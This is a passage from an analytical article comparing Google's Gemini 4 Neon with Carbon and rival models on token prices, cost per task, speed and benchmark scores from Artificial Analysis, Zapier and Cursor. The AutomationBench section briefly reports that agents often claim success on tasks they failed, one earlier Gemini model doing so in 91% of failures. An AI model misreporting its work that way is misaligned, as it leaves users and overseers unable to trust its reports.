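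Google has been open about its methods in the past. The May document distinguishes scores Google computed from those it took from public leaderboards, and the model card for Gemini 3.7 Flash refers readers to a methodology page. On 23 November, five days after Neon's release, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index listed a card for Argon but none for Neon. To repeat the comparison properly, an outside tester would need each model's thinking level, the harness and the number of attempts for all 18 tests.

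## Token prices and what they imply for the cost of a task

Neon costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Cached input costs $0.15 per million tokens, a 95% discount, according to the launch announcement quoted in らぼまる's *Google DeepMind、Gemini 4 Neonを発表 API提供開始* (2026). Google's *Gemini Developer API pricing* gives the same rates. Thinking tokens are billed as output, so each one costs five times as much as an uncached input token and a hundred times as much as a cached one.

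Customers can pay less for slower service or more for faster service. Batch requests, which Google processes in bulk, and flex requests, which may have to wait for spare capacity, cost half the usual rate. Priority requests cost 80% more, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing*. The table gives prices per million tokens for input, cached input and output, in that order.

| Type of request | Neon | Carbon through 30 November | Carbon from 1 December |
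|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3 / $0.15 / $15 | $2 / $0.10 / $10 | $4 / $0.20 / $20 |
| Batch or flex | $1.50 / $0.075 / $7.50 | $1 / $0.05 / $5 | $2 / $0.10 / $10 |
| Priority | $5.40 / $0.27 / $27 | $3.60 / $0.18 / $18 | $7.20 / $0.36 / $36 |

A company that can wait overnight for its contracts to be checked can pay Neon's batch price, which is the same as Hydrogen's ordinary price. TrustList found no surcharge for long prompts. Google Cloud charges 10% more for both Neon and Carbon when a customer wants processing in a particular region.

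RuntimeWire reported the price from Google's billing pages about two and a quarter hours before Kavukcuoglu's announcement of the model, timestamped 21:00 UTC on 18 November.

### Carbon's promotional price

When Neon came out, Carbon was on sale at half price. Artificial Analysis noted on launch day that Neon's $3/$15 was 50% above Carbon's promotional $2/$10 and 25% below Carbon's standard $4/$20. Google had announced the coming increase on 10 November, when it released Carbon to developers, but EconoTimes' *Google Sets Gemini 4 Carbon API Rates at $4 and $20* (2026) pointed out that Google gave no hour or time zone for the change.

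The increase took effect as planned. Google's price list now shows Carbon at $4/$20, and Faisal (2026), in *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End*, reported on 1 December that the rates had doubled for every type of request. In Faisal's example, a coding agent's call with 20,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens cost $0.09 with Carbon in November and now costs $0.18. The same call has cost $0.135 with Neon throughout.

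For its first 13 days on sale, Neon cost more per token than Carbon. During that period, Google's promise of "a lower cost" could hold only for customers whose tasks needed far fewer tokens with Neon.

On Google Cloud, the promotion gave customers credits worth 50% of their net spending on the model. Charges before credits may therefore have shown Carbon at its standard price even in November. If Glean calculated its 60% figure from such charges, it was comparing Neon with a Carbon price that few customers were paying at the time.

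### From token prices to the cost of a task

The cost of a task is the number of tokens of each kind multiplied by the price of that kind, added up over every call to the model:

Cost = (new input × input price + cached input × cached price + output × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

The date repair described earlier used 10,000 tokens of new input, 15,000 of cached input and 2,500 of output. With Neon, these cost $0.03, $0.002 and $0.0375, so the whole repair costs about 7 cents. Cached input makes up more than half the tokens but only 3% of the bill.

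Each of Neon's three prices is exactly 75% of Carbon's standard price and 150% of its promotional price. This makes the comparison simple when both models use the same mix of tokens. Let r be the number of tokens Neon uses on a task divided by the number Carbon uses. Then:

- at Carbon's standard price, Neon's cost is 0.75r times Carbon's;
- at Carbon's promotional price, it is 1.5r times Carbon's.

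Dividing a claimed cost ratio by 0.75 or 1.5 gives the token use that would produce it. The table shows the results for the two savings reported at Neon's launch and for the point where the two models cost the same.

| | Neon's cost ÷ Carbon's | r needed at Carbon's standard price | r needed at Carbon's promotional price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Google's 32% saving | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
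| Glean's 60% of the cost | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

At standard prices, the claims are easy to believe. Neon has to use 9% fewer tokens than Carbon to match Google's figure and 20% fewer to match Glean's. It could use up to a third more tokens than Carbon and still cost less. At promotional prices, Neon would have to use less than half as many tokens as Carbon to match either figure. That is possible on some tasks, or with Neon at a lower thinking level, but it is a much stronger claim.

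If both figures assume standard prices, Google's ratio of 0.68 becomes 1.36 at Carbon's promotional price, and Glean's 0.60 becomes 1.20. A customer who switched on 18 November for the reported savings would have paid 20% to 36% more until the end of the month.

The thinking level can affect cost more than the promotion does. Artificial Analysis found that Neon at high costs less than half as much as Carbon at standard prices, which implies an r below 0.67 if the mix of tokens was the same. Neon at high would therefore have been slightly cheaper than Carbon even in November. At xhigh, Neon wrote about 15% more output than Carbon and would have been much more expensive.

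### A longer task in dollars

Aleinikov works out the cost of a coding session with ten calls to the model. Each call sends 80,000 tokens of cached input and 4,000 of new input, and returns 6,000 tokens of output. The session totals 800,000 cached input tokens, 40,000 new input tokens and 60,000 output tokens.

| | Neon | Carbon, promotional | Carbon, standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | $0.12 | $0.08 | $0.16 |
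| New input | $0.12 | $0.08 | $0.16 |
| Output | $0.90 | $0.60 | $1.20 |
| Whole session | $1.14 | $0.76 | $1.52 |

Without caching, the session would cost $3.42 with Neon, three times as much as with caching. Caching depends on requests beginning with the same tokens, so a harness that changes something near the start of the prompt on every call, such as the current time, could lose most of the discount. Fixing that would save a developer more than switching from Carbon to Neon.

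Aleinikov's total treats the 80,000 tokens as already cached at the first call, so it is slightly too low for a session that starts with an empty cache. Paying the full input price for them once raises Neon's total to about $1.37 and Carbon's to $1.82, which leaves the ratio of Neon's cost to Carbon's at 0.75.

### Why counting tokens is not enough

The simple ratio fails when the two models use different mixes of tokens. Suppose Carbon completes Aleinikov's session as described, and Neon does the same job in one of three ways:

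| | Cached input | New input | Output | All tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon, 10 calls | 800,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 900,000 | $1.52 |
| Neon, same token use | 800,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 900,000 | $1.14 |
| Neon, 6 calls and more thinking | 480,000 | 24,000 | 90,000 | 594,000 | $1.49 |
| Neon, 14 calls and the same total output | 1,120,000 | 56,000 | 60,000 | 1,236,000 | $1.24 |

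With six calls, Neon uses 34% fewer tokens than Carbon, so the simple ratio gives a cost of about $0.75. Neon actually costs almost twice that, only 2% less than Carbon, because it used fewer tokens that were mostly cheap cached ones but added expensive output tokens. With 14 calls, Neon uses 37% more tokens than Carbon, which is above the break-even point of 33%, but it still costs 19% less.

Weighting each kind of token by its share of Carbon's bill corrects the ratio. In this session, output accounts for 79% of Carbon's cost, and new and cached input for about 10.5% each. Neon's cost relative to Carbon's is 0.75 times the weighted average of the three token ratios. In the version with six calls, Neon uses 1.5 times as many output tokens as Carbon and 0.6 times as many of each kind of input token, so the weighted average is 1.31 and the cost ratio is 0.98.

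The cost of most agent work depends mainly on output tokens per task, including thinking tokens. Google reported that Neon needed about half as many tokens as Carbon on ExploitGym, but the saving can't be calculated without knowing which tokens Google counted. The cost of a job that is mostly reading, such as searching a new set of documents for one clause, depends more on new input tokens.

Google says Neon had processed 100 trillion tokens through the API by 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026), which warns that this figure doesn't measure revenue. At ordinary rates, customers would pay $15 million for that many tokens if all were cached input and $1.5 billion if all were output. With the mix of tokens in Aleinikov's session, they would pay about $127 million.

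### Charges that change the ratio

Some charges are the same for both models, which reduces Neon's percentage saving. Google provides 5,000 free Google Search requests a month, shared across its recent models, and then charges $14 per thousand. One request to the model can trigger several searches, and Google charges for each. If the coding session above also needed 50 paid searches, they would add $0.70 to each bill. Neon would then cost $1.84 and Carbon $2.22, a saving of 17% instead of 25%.

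From 12 January 2027, Google Cloud will charge $3.75 per million tokens for writing Neon's input to the cache. It lists no such charge for Carbon. Judging by the layout of the price list, the new rate probably replaces the $3 input price for those tokens. If so, the cost of the session that starts with an empty cache would rise from $1.37 to $1.46 with Neon, or from 75% to 80% of Carbon's cost. Short tasks would lose more of the saving because they have fewer later calls that can reuse the cached input.

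Failed requests can also cost money. Google Cloud normally charges only for requests that succeed, but since 13 November it has charged for the retrievable part of any answer longer than 32,000 tokens, even if the request times out. This matters most at high thinking levels, where long outputs are more likely.

### Rivals' prices

Anthropic charges $4/$20 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Faisal, the same as Carbon's standard price. Claude Fable 5.2 reportedly costs $8/$40, and GPT-6.2 Sol $2/$10.

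| Model | Price | Neon's price as a share of it | Neon is cheaper if it uses fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8/$40 | 37.5% | 2.67 times as many tokens |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4/$20 | 75% | 1.33 times as many tokens |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2/$10 | 150% | 0.67 times as many tokens |

Google claims that Neon at high costs 50% to 80% less per task than rival frontier models. At these token prices, Neon could cost 50% less than Fable while using a third more tokens. To cost 50% less than Opus, it would have to use a third fewer tokens, and to cost 50% less than Sol, two thirds fewer. The claim is therefore most plausible for the expensive models and least plausible for Sol, which Google nevertheless included in its benchmark table. Google also claims that Neon at xhigh costs at least 36% less than rivals at their top settings, which would require Neon to use at most 43% as many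 tokens as Sol.

These figures are rougher than the comparison with Carbon. Companies divide text into tokens differently, so the same document can contain more tokens for one model than another. Their discounts for cached input can also differ. Aleinikov puts the cost of the coding session with Opus at $1.52, which is correct only if Anthropic charges $0.20 per million cached tokens. At $0.40, the session would cost $1.68.

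### Flat subscriptions

Subscribers pay nothing extra for each task they give Neon, even if they choose xhigh every time. EconoTimes lists Google AI Pro at $19.99 a month and AI Ultra, which has higher limits on Neon use, from about $99.99. Carbon's price increase on 1 December did not change these fees.

A subscription's value depends on how much work the subscriber can finish before reaching a limit. At API rates, $19.99 would pay for about 17 of Aleinikov's coding sessions with Neon and $99.99 for about 87. A subscriber who runs more sessions than that in a month, if the plan's limits allow it, pays less per session than a developer using the API.

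It is unclear how Google counts Neon and Carbon tasks toward those limits. If it counts by computing cost, the allowance will last longer with a model that needs fewer or cheaper tokens, and the calculations above still roughly apply. If it counts requests, a long, expensive answer uses no more of the allowance than a short one, so subscribers have little reason to care which model is cheaper and would do better to choose by quality and waiting time.

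## Measurements by Artificial Analysis

The company Artificial Analysis tests and ranks AI models. VentureBeat describes it as independent and reports that developers and corporate buyers watch its rankings closely. It also sells to the industry it ranks. Artificial Analysis (2025) advertised benchmarking help and subscriptions for AI labs and other companies, with subscriptions starting at $3,000 a quarter. These sales are a reason for some caution, but the company publishes its procedures in detail and runs every model through the same tests. It has also measured Neon's quality, cost and time together, which makes its results the fullest outside check on Google's claims.

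### What the Intelligence Index combines

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Each category counts for a quarter. Artificial Analysis lists these tests for version 5.0.1, which Google cites in its benchmark table:

| Test | What the model does | Tasks | Attempts at each | Weight |
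|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Produces reports, spreadsheets and slides for long business projects | 91 | 1 | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Completes office workflows across several apps | 657 | 1 | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes code in open-source projects | 132 | 3 | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Does technical jobs in a terminal | 66 | 3 | 10% |
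| Terminal-Bench-Science | Does scientific research jobs in a terminal | 70 | 3 | 15% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves research-level physics problems | 40 | 5 | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience | Answers factual questions, or admits it doesn't know | 3,000 | 1 | 15% |
| HLE-Diamond | Answers very difficult academic questions | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |

When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 in October, it said that 60% of the index uses private tests or withheld answers. A developer can't train a model on answers it has never seen, so scores on this part are harder to inflate.

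Artificial Analysis runs every model in the same harness on a given benchmark. It uses the simple mini-SWE harness for Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, and its own harness, Stirrup, for FrontierCode, AA-Briefcase and CritPt. Neon therefore ran without Antigravity, which helped it score 39.0% on SWE-sweep.

### A one-point lead over Carbon

Artificial Analysis gives Neon 61 points at the xhigh setting and Carbon 60 at high. Neon matches Carbon when both are set to high. Neon ranks third, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, both at their highest setting.

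Carbon has no xhigh level, so the 61 and the 60 are each model's result at its top setting. Artificial Analysis has tested Carbon at all three of its levels, adding results for medium and low in early November.

The launch article gives no margin of error for these scores. Artificial Analysis calculates 95% confidence intervals for AA-Briefcase ratings, but the methodology describes none for the overall index. The number of attempts gives a rough idea of how much luck matters. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks with three attempts each, and 14 more successes in those 210 attempts would raise a model's index score by a full point. For a model that passes about 70% of attempts, chance could easily shift the total by six or seven successes, about half an index point, from one run to the next. The shift would be smaller if the model always passed or always failed most tasks. But eight other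 tests add their own variation, so a one-point lead is close to a tie.

Much of that lead probably comes from AA-Briefcase. Its results are Elo ratings, like those used in chess, based mainly on comparisons of two models' work on the same task. To fit them into the index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. Neon at xhigh is rated 1700, and Artificial Analysis rated Carbon 1609 in October. The 91-point difference amounts to about 0.7 points on the index. Each model tried each of the 91 tasks only once.

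Carbon's score has risen from 59 to 60 since October, a change as large as Neon's lead, and Claude Opus 5.5's has risen from 58 to 59. Both changes are probably due to Artificial Analysis regrading every model's CritPt answers in November, after CritPt's developers improved the grading. Carbon's cost per task stayed at $7.76, which is consistent with the company regrading old answers without running the model again. Raschka, who keeps a dated collection of these scores, warns that differences between versions of the index can reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

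### How the company calculates cost and time

In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) began publishing weighted averages of cost, time and output tokens per task. To calculate cost, it adds up the price of the input, cached input, thinking tokens and answers for each of the nine tests in its index, divides by the number of tasks, and multiplies by the test's weight. The cost per task is the sum of the nine results.

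In three of the tests behind this average, which carry 30% of the weight, the model answers questions in one turn without tools. The other six involve tools, and an AA-Briefcase task can run to 500 turns. If a question costs 20 cents on average, the overall average of $6.44 means that tasks with tools cost about $9 each. Someone who asks Neon an ordinary question will pay far less than $6.44.

Costs from different versions of the index aren't comparable either. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* put Argon's cost at $1.99 per task at half the standard price, which would be about $4 at the standard price. On version 5, Argon costs $7.68 per task at the standard price, almost twice as much, because the new tests take more work.

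Artificial Analysis calculates the time per task from token counts and doesn't time each job with a clock:

Time per task = output tokens per task ÷ output speed

The company applies the formula to each test and weights the results in the same way as the costs. The formula counts the time a model spends reasoning but leaves out the wait before the first token and the time tools take. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* now describes the speed as "end-to-end", which might include some of the waiting, but the formula reproduces the published times for both models. Carbon writes 123,000 tokens per task at about 57 per second, which takes 36 minutes. Neon at xhigh writes about 15% more tokens (141,000) at about 110 per second, which takes 21 minutes.

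### Where the saving comes from

| | Neon, xhigh | Carbon, high |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 61 | 60 |
| Cost per task at standard prices | $6.44 | $7.76 |
| Output tokens per task | about 141,000 | 123,000 |
| Output speed, tokens per second | about 110 | about 57 |
| Calculated time per task | about 21 minutes | about 36 minutes |

At xhigh, Neon costs 17% less than Carbon. Its lower prices would bring the cost down to $5.82 if it used as many tokens as Carbon, but it uses more, which adds 62 cents and cancels about a third of the saving. Free Press Journal's explanation that Neon saves money by using fewer tokens is therefore wrong for xhigh.

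The explanation does work for high, where Neon costs less than half as much as Carbon at the standard price, or less than $3.88 per task. For its cost to be that low, Neon must use at least a third fewer tokens than Carbon, with each kind of token weighted by its share of the bill.

A drop this large between two neighboring effort levels is plausible. In October, Claude Opus 5.5's cost per task rose from $0.98 at low effort to $10.04 at maximum effort, and its score rose from 35 to 58. Going from high to xhigh raises Neon's score by only about one point and its cost by at least two thirds.

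The AI-generated article on Sina Finance gives a cost of $3.74 for Neon at high and $4.90 for Carbon at its promotional price, and attributes the calculation to Artificial Analysis. The Neon figure is believable because it is 48% of Carbon's full-price cost of $7.76, which fits "less than half". The Carbon figure is not, because the same tasks would cost $3.88 at half price. The $4.90 may belong to another setting or model, or it may be a mistake.

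The error makes Neon look like much better value in November than it was. If Carbon had cost $4.90, Neon at high would have been 24% cheaper during the promotion. At Carbon's correct cost of $3.88, Neon at high was only 4% cheaper, and Neon at xhigh cost 66% more than Carbon.

These results also make it unlikely that Google's 32% saving came from the Intelligence Index. If $3.74 is right, Neon at high costs 52% less than Carbon at Carbon's standard price and 4% less at its promotional price. Voss attributes the 32% to Google's own testing, which would explain the difference.

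### Is Neon three times as fast at high?

Artificial Analysis' written results give Neon's time per task only at xhigh. At that setting, Neon takes about 60% as long as Carbon, because it uses 1.15 times as many tokens but outputs them 1.93 times as fast (1.15 ÷ 1.93 ≈ 0.60). That makes it 1.7 times as fast overall, well below the threefold speed Glean reported.

The time at high matters more, because high is the default and the level at which the two models have the same score. At the same output speeds, Neon would be three times as fast as Carbon if it wrote 36% fewer tokens. This table shows the time for several possible levels of token use:

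| Neon's output tokens as a share of Carbon's | Neon's time per task | Neon's speed relative to Carbon's |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19 minutes | 1.9 times |
| 80% | 15 minutes | 2.4 times |
| 64% | 12 minutes | 3.0 times |
| 50% | 9 minutes | 3.9 times |

Neon's cost at high can be used to estimate which row is right. If Neon costs $3.74 per task, its token use, again weighted by cost, is 64% of Carbon's. If its output tokens fell by the same proportion as its other tokens, Neon would take about 12 minutes, a third of Carbon's time. The $3.74 figure is secondhand, but on the same assumption, "less than half" the cost still implies at least 2.9 times the speed.

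The assumption may not hold, because output tokens account for only about a third of the cost on this index. Carbon's 123,000 output tokens cost $2.46 of its $7.76, and most of the rest pays for input. In Aleinikov's coding session, by contrast, output made up 79% of the bill. When Artificial Analysis lowered Neon's level, output and input could have fallen by different amounts, since a lower level reduces output directly by cutting thinking and may also reduce input by leading to fewer calls. At xhigh, Neon writes 15% more output than Carbon and uses about 11% more tokens by cost. If these two measures are also close at high, about 12 minutes is a reasonable estimate of the time.

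This is the best independent support for Glean's threefold figure, but it applies only to the time a model spends writing. If searches and software tests added ten minutes to each model's time, Carbon would take 46 minutes and Neon 22, making Neon 2.1 times as fast.

### Cost compared with rivals

Google's claim that Neon at xhigh costs at least 36% less than rivals at their top settings almost exactly matches the gap between Neon and Claude Opus 5.5 on the index. Neon cost $6.44, 36% less than the $10.04 that Artificial Analysis measured for Opus 5.5 in October. Neon also cost 51% less than Fable 5.2's predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1, which cost $13.04.

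OpenAI's models are cheaper on this index. In October, GPT-6 Astra cost $6.25 per task at its maximum setting, slightly less than Neon at xhigh. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 and cost $1.27 per task, about a fifth of Neon's cost at xhigh and a third of its likely cost at high. Neon now competes with newer versions of these models, which may cost more. But GPT-6.2 Sol would have to cost about $10 per task, eight times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol, for Neon at xhigh to cost 36% less. The day before Neon's release, Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's new models made up most of the Pareto frontier for cost per task.

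Google's cost claim therefore holds on the index against Anthropic's models but almost certainly fails against Sol. For a customer who can accept a score a few points lower, Sol is a better first comparison for Neon than Opus is.

### Coding agents

Artificial Analysis runs every model in the same harness for its Intelligence Index, but its Coding Agent Index tests models in the software people normally use them with. Neon ran in Antigravity's command-line version, and the Claude models ran in Claude Code.

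| Model | Level | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neon | xhigh | 59 | $6.86 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | xhigh | 58 | $15.47 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | max | 58 | $12.61 |
| Carbon | high | 55 | No figure given |

Artificial Analysis puts Neon's lead over Carbon at three points, although the rounded scores differ by four. Rounding could explain the difference. Voss gives Neon's score as 58.6, so if Carbon scored 55.4, for example, the lead would be 3.2 points, but the rounded scores would be 59 and 55. Neon's lead over the two Claude models is too small to mean much, and Artificial Analysis describes the three as "in line".

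The models' scores are almost equal, but their costs differ much more. Neon costs 46% less per task than Opus and 56% less than Fable. Dividing each cost by the score gives roughly $12 per success for Neon, $22 for Opus and $27 for Fable. The comparison isn't quite even, because Fable ran at xhigh rather than its maximum setting, where it could have scored higher at a higher cost.

Carbon also scored 59 on this index in October, when Opus scored 62. Both models now score four points lower, so Artificial Analysis has probably made the index harder. The October version used an older edition of FrontierCode. Neon's 59 and Carbon's old 59 are therefore not evidence that the two models are equal at coding.

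These results depend on the harness as well as the model, so the FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench scores in the main index are more useful to a company that builds its own harness.

### Long documents: high beats xhigh

On GDP.pdf, Neon scores 33.4% at high, in line with the best results Artificial Analysis has measured, but only 28.0% at xhigh. Carbon scores 28.4% at high.

Surge AI created the test, and Artificial Analysis runs its own version of it. The 100 tasks cover ten professional fields and draw on 4,592 pages. The model receives the extracted text and images of the pages and must answer in one turn without tools. Another AI model checks the answer against a list of criteria, about 13 per task on average. An attempt succeeds only if the answer meets all of them.

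Under this strict rule, one missing detail in a contract summary fails the whole attempt, so small differences in quality produce larger differences in the pass rate. Suppose that every task has 13 criteria and that a model has the same, independent chance of meeting each one. A model that meets 92% of the criteria would then pass about 34% of its attempts, and one that meets 90.5% would pass about 27%. Neon's answers at xhigh may therefore be only slightly worse than its answers at high.

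Neon passed 167 of 500 attempts at high and 140 at xhigh. If the attempts were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time. The reversal is probably real, but it could shrink considerably if the test were repeated. Artificial Analysis offers no explanation. Longer reasoning might lead the model to revise a correct reading or leave details out of its final answer.

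GDP.pdf makes up only 5% of the Intelligence Index, so the drop lowers Neon's overall score by about 0.3 points. The drop matters more to a company that checks a thousand contracts a week, which has reason to try the default level first because xhigh costs more and may give worse results.

### Business projects and visual files

AA-Briefcase gives a model a business problem that would take a team several weeks, with files such as chat logs, spreadsheets and interview transcripts. The model works on one task at a time, without internet access or feedback, and produces finished documents. Other AI models judge whether the work meets set requirements, how good the analysis is and how professional the documents look.

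Neon's rating of 1700 at xhigh is 91 points above Carbon's October rating. On the usual Elo scale, this means Neon would win about 63% of direct comparisons with Carbon. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest October rating, at 1812, and Neon would win only about a third of comparisons with it.

Neon is strongest in presentation, where its rating of 1771 is the highest Artificial Analysis has recorded, 45 points above Sonnet 5.5 and 173 above Carbon in October. The lead over Sonnet 5.5 is modest, equal to winning about 56% of the time, but the improvement on Carbon is large. For people who send finished slide decks to clients, this may matter more than Neon's one-point lead on the Intelligence Index.

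The judges include a Gemini model, which might favor output from Gemini models. Artificial Analysis reduces this risk by dividing the judging evenly among three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Google has a more direct interest in the last test, Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA), because Google DeepMind designed it. Artificial Analysis helped launch it on 10 November, the day Carbon became generally available. MKA tests office work that depends on complex visual files, and it is not part of the Intelligence Index. Neon scores 56% on its main measure, two points above Carbon and one below Claude Fable 5.2, which leads. A company that designs a test can choose tasks that suit its own models, even unintentionally. Any such advantage was not enough to put Google first, but Neon's two-point gain over Carbon is weak evidence of progress.

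## Tests of office work, coding and reasoning by Zapier, Cursor and SimpleBench

Three more organizations have published both scores and costs for Neon and Carbon. Zapier, which sells software for automating office work, runs AutomationBench. The coding tool Cursor has its own test, CursorBench. SimpleBench consists of trick questions and everyday reasoning problems. Neon scored higher than Carbon on all three, sometimes only slightly. The cost comparison depends heavily on Neon's thinking level and on which of Carbon's two prices the tester used.

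### AutomationBench

Each task on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* takes place in a small simulated company with customer records, email, spreadsheets and support cases. The agent receives one request and works alone for up to 50 steps. When it stops, a program checks the company's data and ignores the agent's reply, so an agent gets no credit for saying the job is done. Agents often report success when they have failed. In one Zapier analysis, an earlier Gemini model did so in 91% of its failures.

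In one sample task, the agent is asked to mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and notify the right team. The records contain three companies with similar names, and the spreadsheet has both an old exchange rate and a new one. The rule for who should get the notice is in an email that the request doesn't mention. The agent must convert €120,000 to $156,000 at the newer rate, send that figure to the executive team, and alert the support team because the customer's parent company has a critical case open. The program makes six checks, three of them for emails sent to the wrong people, and the agent must pass all six.

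| Model and level | Tasks completed, out of 657 | Score | Cost per task | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neon, high | 357 | 54.34% | $0.88 | $1.62 |
| Neon, xhigh | 370 | 56.32% | $1.69 | $3.00 |
| Carbon, high | 354 | 53.88% | $2.12 | $3.93 |

The cost per completed task is the cost per task divided by the score, so it includes the money spent on failed tasks. By this measure, Neon on its high setting costs 59% less than Carbon.

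Zapier says results typically vary by no more than 1% from run to run. If that means one percentage point, it amounts to six or seven tasks. Neon at high completed three more tasks than Carbon, so the two are effectively tied. Neon at xhigh completed 16 more than Carbon, which is probably a real lead.

Neon completes 13 more tasks at xhigh than at high, but costs 81 cents more per task, or about $532 more for the full test. Each additional completed task therefore costs about $41. If each score could be off by a point, the true figure could be as low as $20, or xhigh could bring no improvement. The extra spending makes sense for a company only if a failed task costs it more than about $41, for example because an employee needs an hour to find and fix the mistake.

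AiSeek reported that Google advertised a score of 56.3% and first place on AutomationBench at Neon's launch. Both claims refer to the xhigh result, but the 32% saving applies to high.

### Which Carbon price Zapier used

Zapier says it uses standard prices for Gemini models on promotion, but its footnote lists only Argon and two older Flash models, not Carbon. Carbon's $2.12 per task is probably based on its standard price anyway. Argon, which has the same standard token prices, cost $1.70 per task at high. If Zapier had used Carbon's promotional price, Carbon would have needed about two and a half times as many tokens as Argon, weighted by price. But the two models cost almost the same on Artificial Analysis's index. Neon's savings at high and xhigh (58% and 20%) are also close to those Artificial Analysis found at Carbon's standard price.

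The leaderboard therefore needed no correction when the promotion ended. Zapier's footnote on 4 December still listed Argon's expired discount, and the results by department were the same as on 23 November.

### Results by department

On 17 November, Carbon or Argon led in each of the six kinds of office work that Zapier tests. Now Neon leads in sales, marketing and finance, and ties with Carbon for first place in operations. Carbon still leads in customer support, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra leads in human resources.

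These leads are mostly small. The published percentages fit groups of 100 to 120 tasks, which would put Neon one task ahead of Argon in sales (58.97% against 58.12%) and six ahead of Carbon in finance (65% against 60%). Zapier also uses each model's score at its best thinking level in each department. Neon has one more level than Carbon, so it has an extra chance to score well by luck. Neon did best at the low level in operations and at medium in finance, which is another reason to doubt that xhigh is worth paying for in every kind of work.

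### A second way of scoring the same tasks

Artificial Analysis scores the same 657 tasks differently for its Intelligence Index, giving partial credit based on the share of objectives a model completes without breaking any of the task's rules (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On this version, *AutomationBench-AA*, Neon scores 79.3% at xhigh and 79.2% at high, and Carbon scores 77.8% at high. Neon's gain from xhigh is therefore 0.1 points, compared with two points on Zapier's leaderboard.

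Both results can be right. If xhigh meets the last unmet objective in 13 tasks, Zapier counts 13 more successes, but the partial-credit average barely rises because those tasks were already mostly complete. Zapier's score is more useful to a company that has to redo any imperfect job, and the partial-credit score is more useful to one whose employees finish what the agent leaves undone.

Carbon and Neon at xhigh both complete about 94% of objectives when Artificial Analysis ignores rule violations. Neon's lead over Carbon on Zapier's test seems to come from breaking fewer rules, such as the one against notifying the wrong team. Zapier's strict scores are much lower than 94% because a single miss fails the whole task, as on GDP.pdf.

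### What Zapier has at stake

Zapier says in *Introducing AutomationBench* that it first built the test to choose models for its own platform. That gives it a reason to measure carefully, but it also uses the leaderboard to advertise, inviting readers to try the latest models in Zapier. The advertising could encourage it to make agents look useful in general, but it has no obvious reason to prefer Google's.

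The test's design is a bigger limitation. Zapier based the tasks on customers' requests but looked for workflows that are difficult to set up, so the agent should succeed more often at simpler office jobs. The agent also can't ask a colleague which Meridian the request refers to, as an employee could.

### CursorBench

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes CursorBench as Cursor's internal test for coding agents. Its tasks come from real sessions in Cursor, involve several files and are deliberately ambiguous. They include finding bugs, planning changes and reviewing code. *Working at the frontier*, Anthropic's article about its customer Cursor, describes one task that consists of a crash report followed by the word "fix".

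Cursor reports a score, cost, token count and number of steps for each thinking level:

| Model and level | Score | Cost per task | Tokens | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neon, low | 45.5% | $1.26 | 19,580 | 26 |
| Neon, medium | 57.7% | $3.07 | 47,059 | 41 |
| Neon, high | 63.7% | $6.54 | 88,596 | 56 |
| Neon, xhigh | 65.4% | $10.67 | 136,273 | 73 |
| Carbon, low | 55.0% | $8.64 | 48,526 | 127 |
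| Carbon, medium | 60.4% | $7.22 | 103,189 | 83 |
| Carbon, high | 61.5% | $8.52 | 114,518 | 97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 58.1% | $11.88 | 213,070 | 144 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 61.3% | $48.11 | 541,003 | 295 |

At their high levels, Neon scores 2.2 points more than Carbon. Cursor warns that small differences may not be statistically meaningful, so this is better evidence that Neon matches Carbon than that it is ahead. Neon's advantage over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 is clearer. Opus at xhigh costs the same as Neon at high, $6.54, but scores 56.7%, seven points less. Neon at medium nearly matches Opus at max for about a quarter of the cost.

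Each additional point costs more as Neon's thinking level rises. The cost is 15 cents per point from low to medium, 58 cents from medium to high, and $2.43 from high to xhigh. If the score is the share of tasks solved, each extra task solved at xhigh costs about $243, six times as much as on AutomationBench.

Carbon costs slightly more at its low thinking level than at high, even though it writes less than half as many tokens. At low, it takes 127 steps instead of 97, and every step sends the model more input. A user who lowers the thinking level to save money could pay more for a worse result.

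Google's launch table used the scores for Neon at xhigh and Opus at max. Cursor still listed no GPT-6.2 model on 1 December, which would explain the missing score for Sol. The models may have been unlisted because of a dispute over access. OpenAI had planned to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November but extended the deadline, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026).

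### Which Carbon price Cursor used

At the high setting, Neon used 23% fewer tokens than Carbon and cost 23% less. Token prices alone don't explain the difference in cost. If both models had used the same mix of tokens, Neon would have cost 42% less than Carbon at Carbon's standard price and 16% more than Carbon at Carbon's promotional price.

The token counts must leave out most of the input. Even if Google charged its output price for all 88,596 of Neon's tokens, they would cost only $1.33, far short of $6.54. The count is probably output alone, and the rest of the bill pays for input:

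| | Output | Input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
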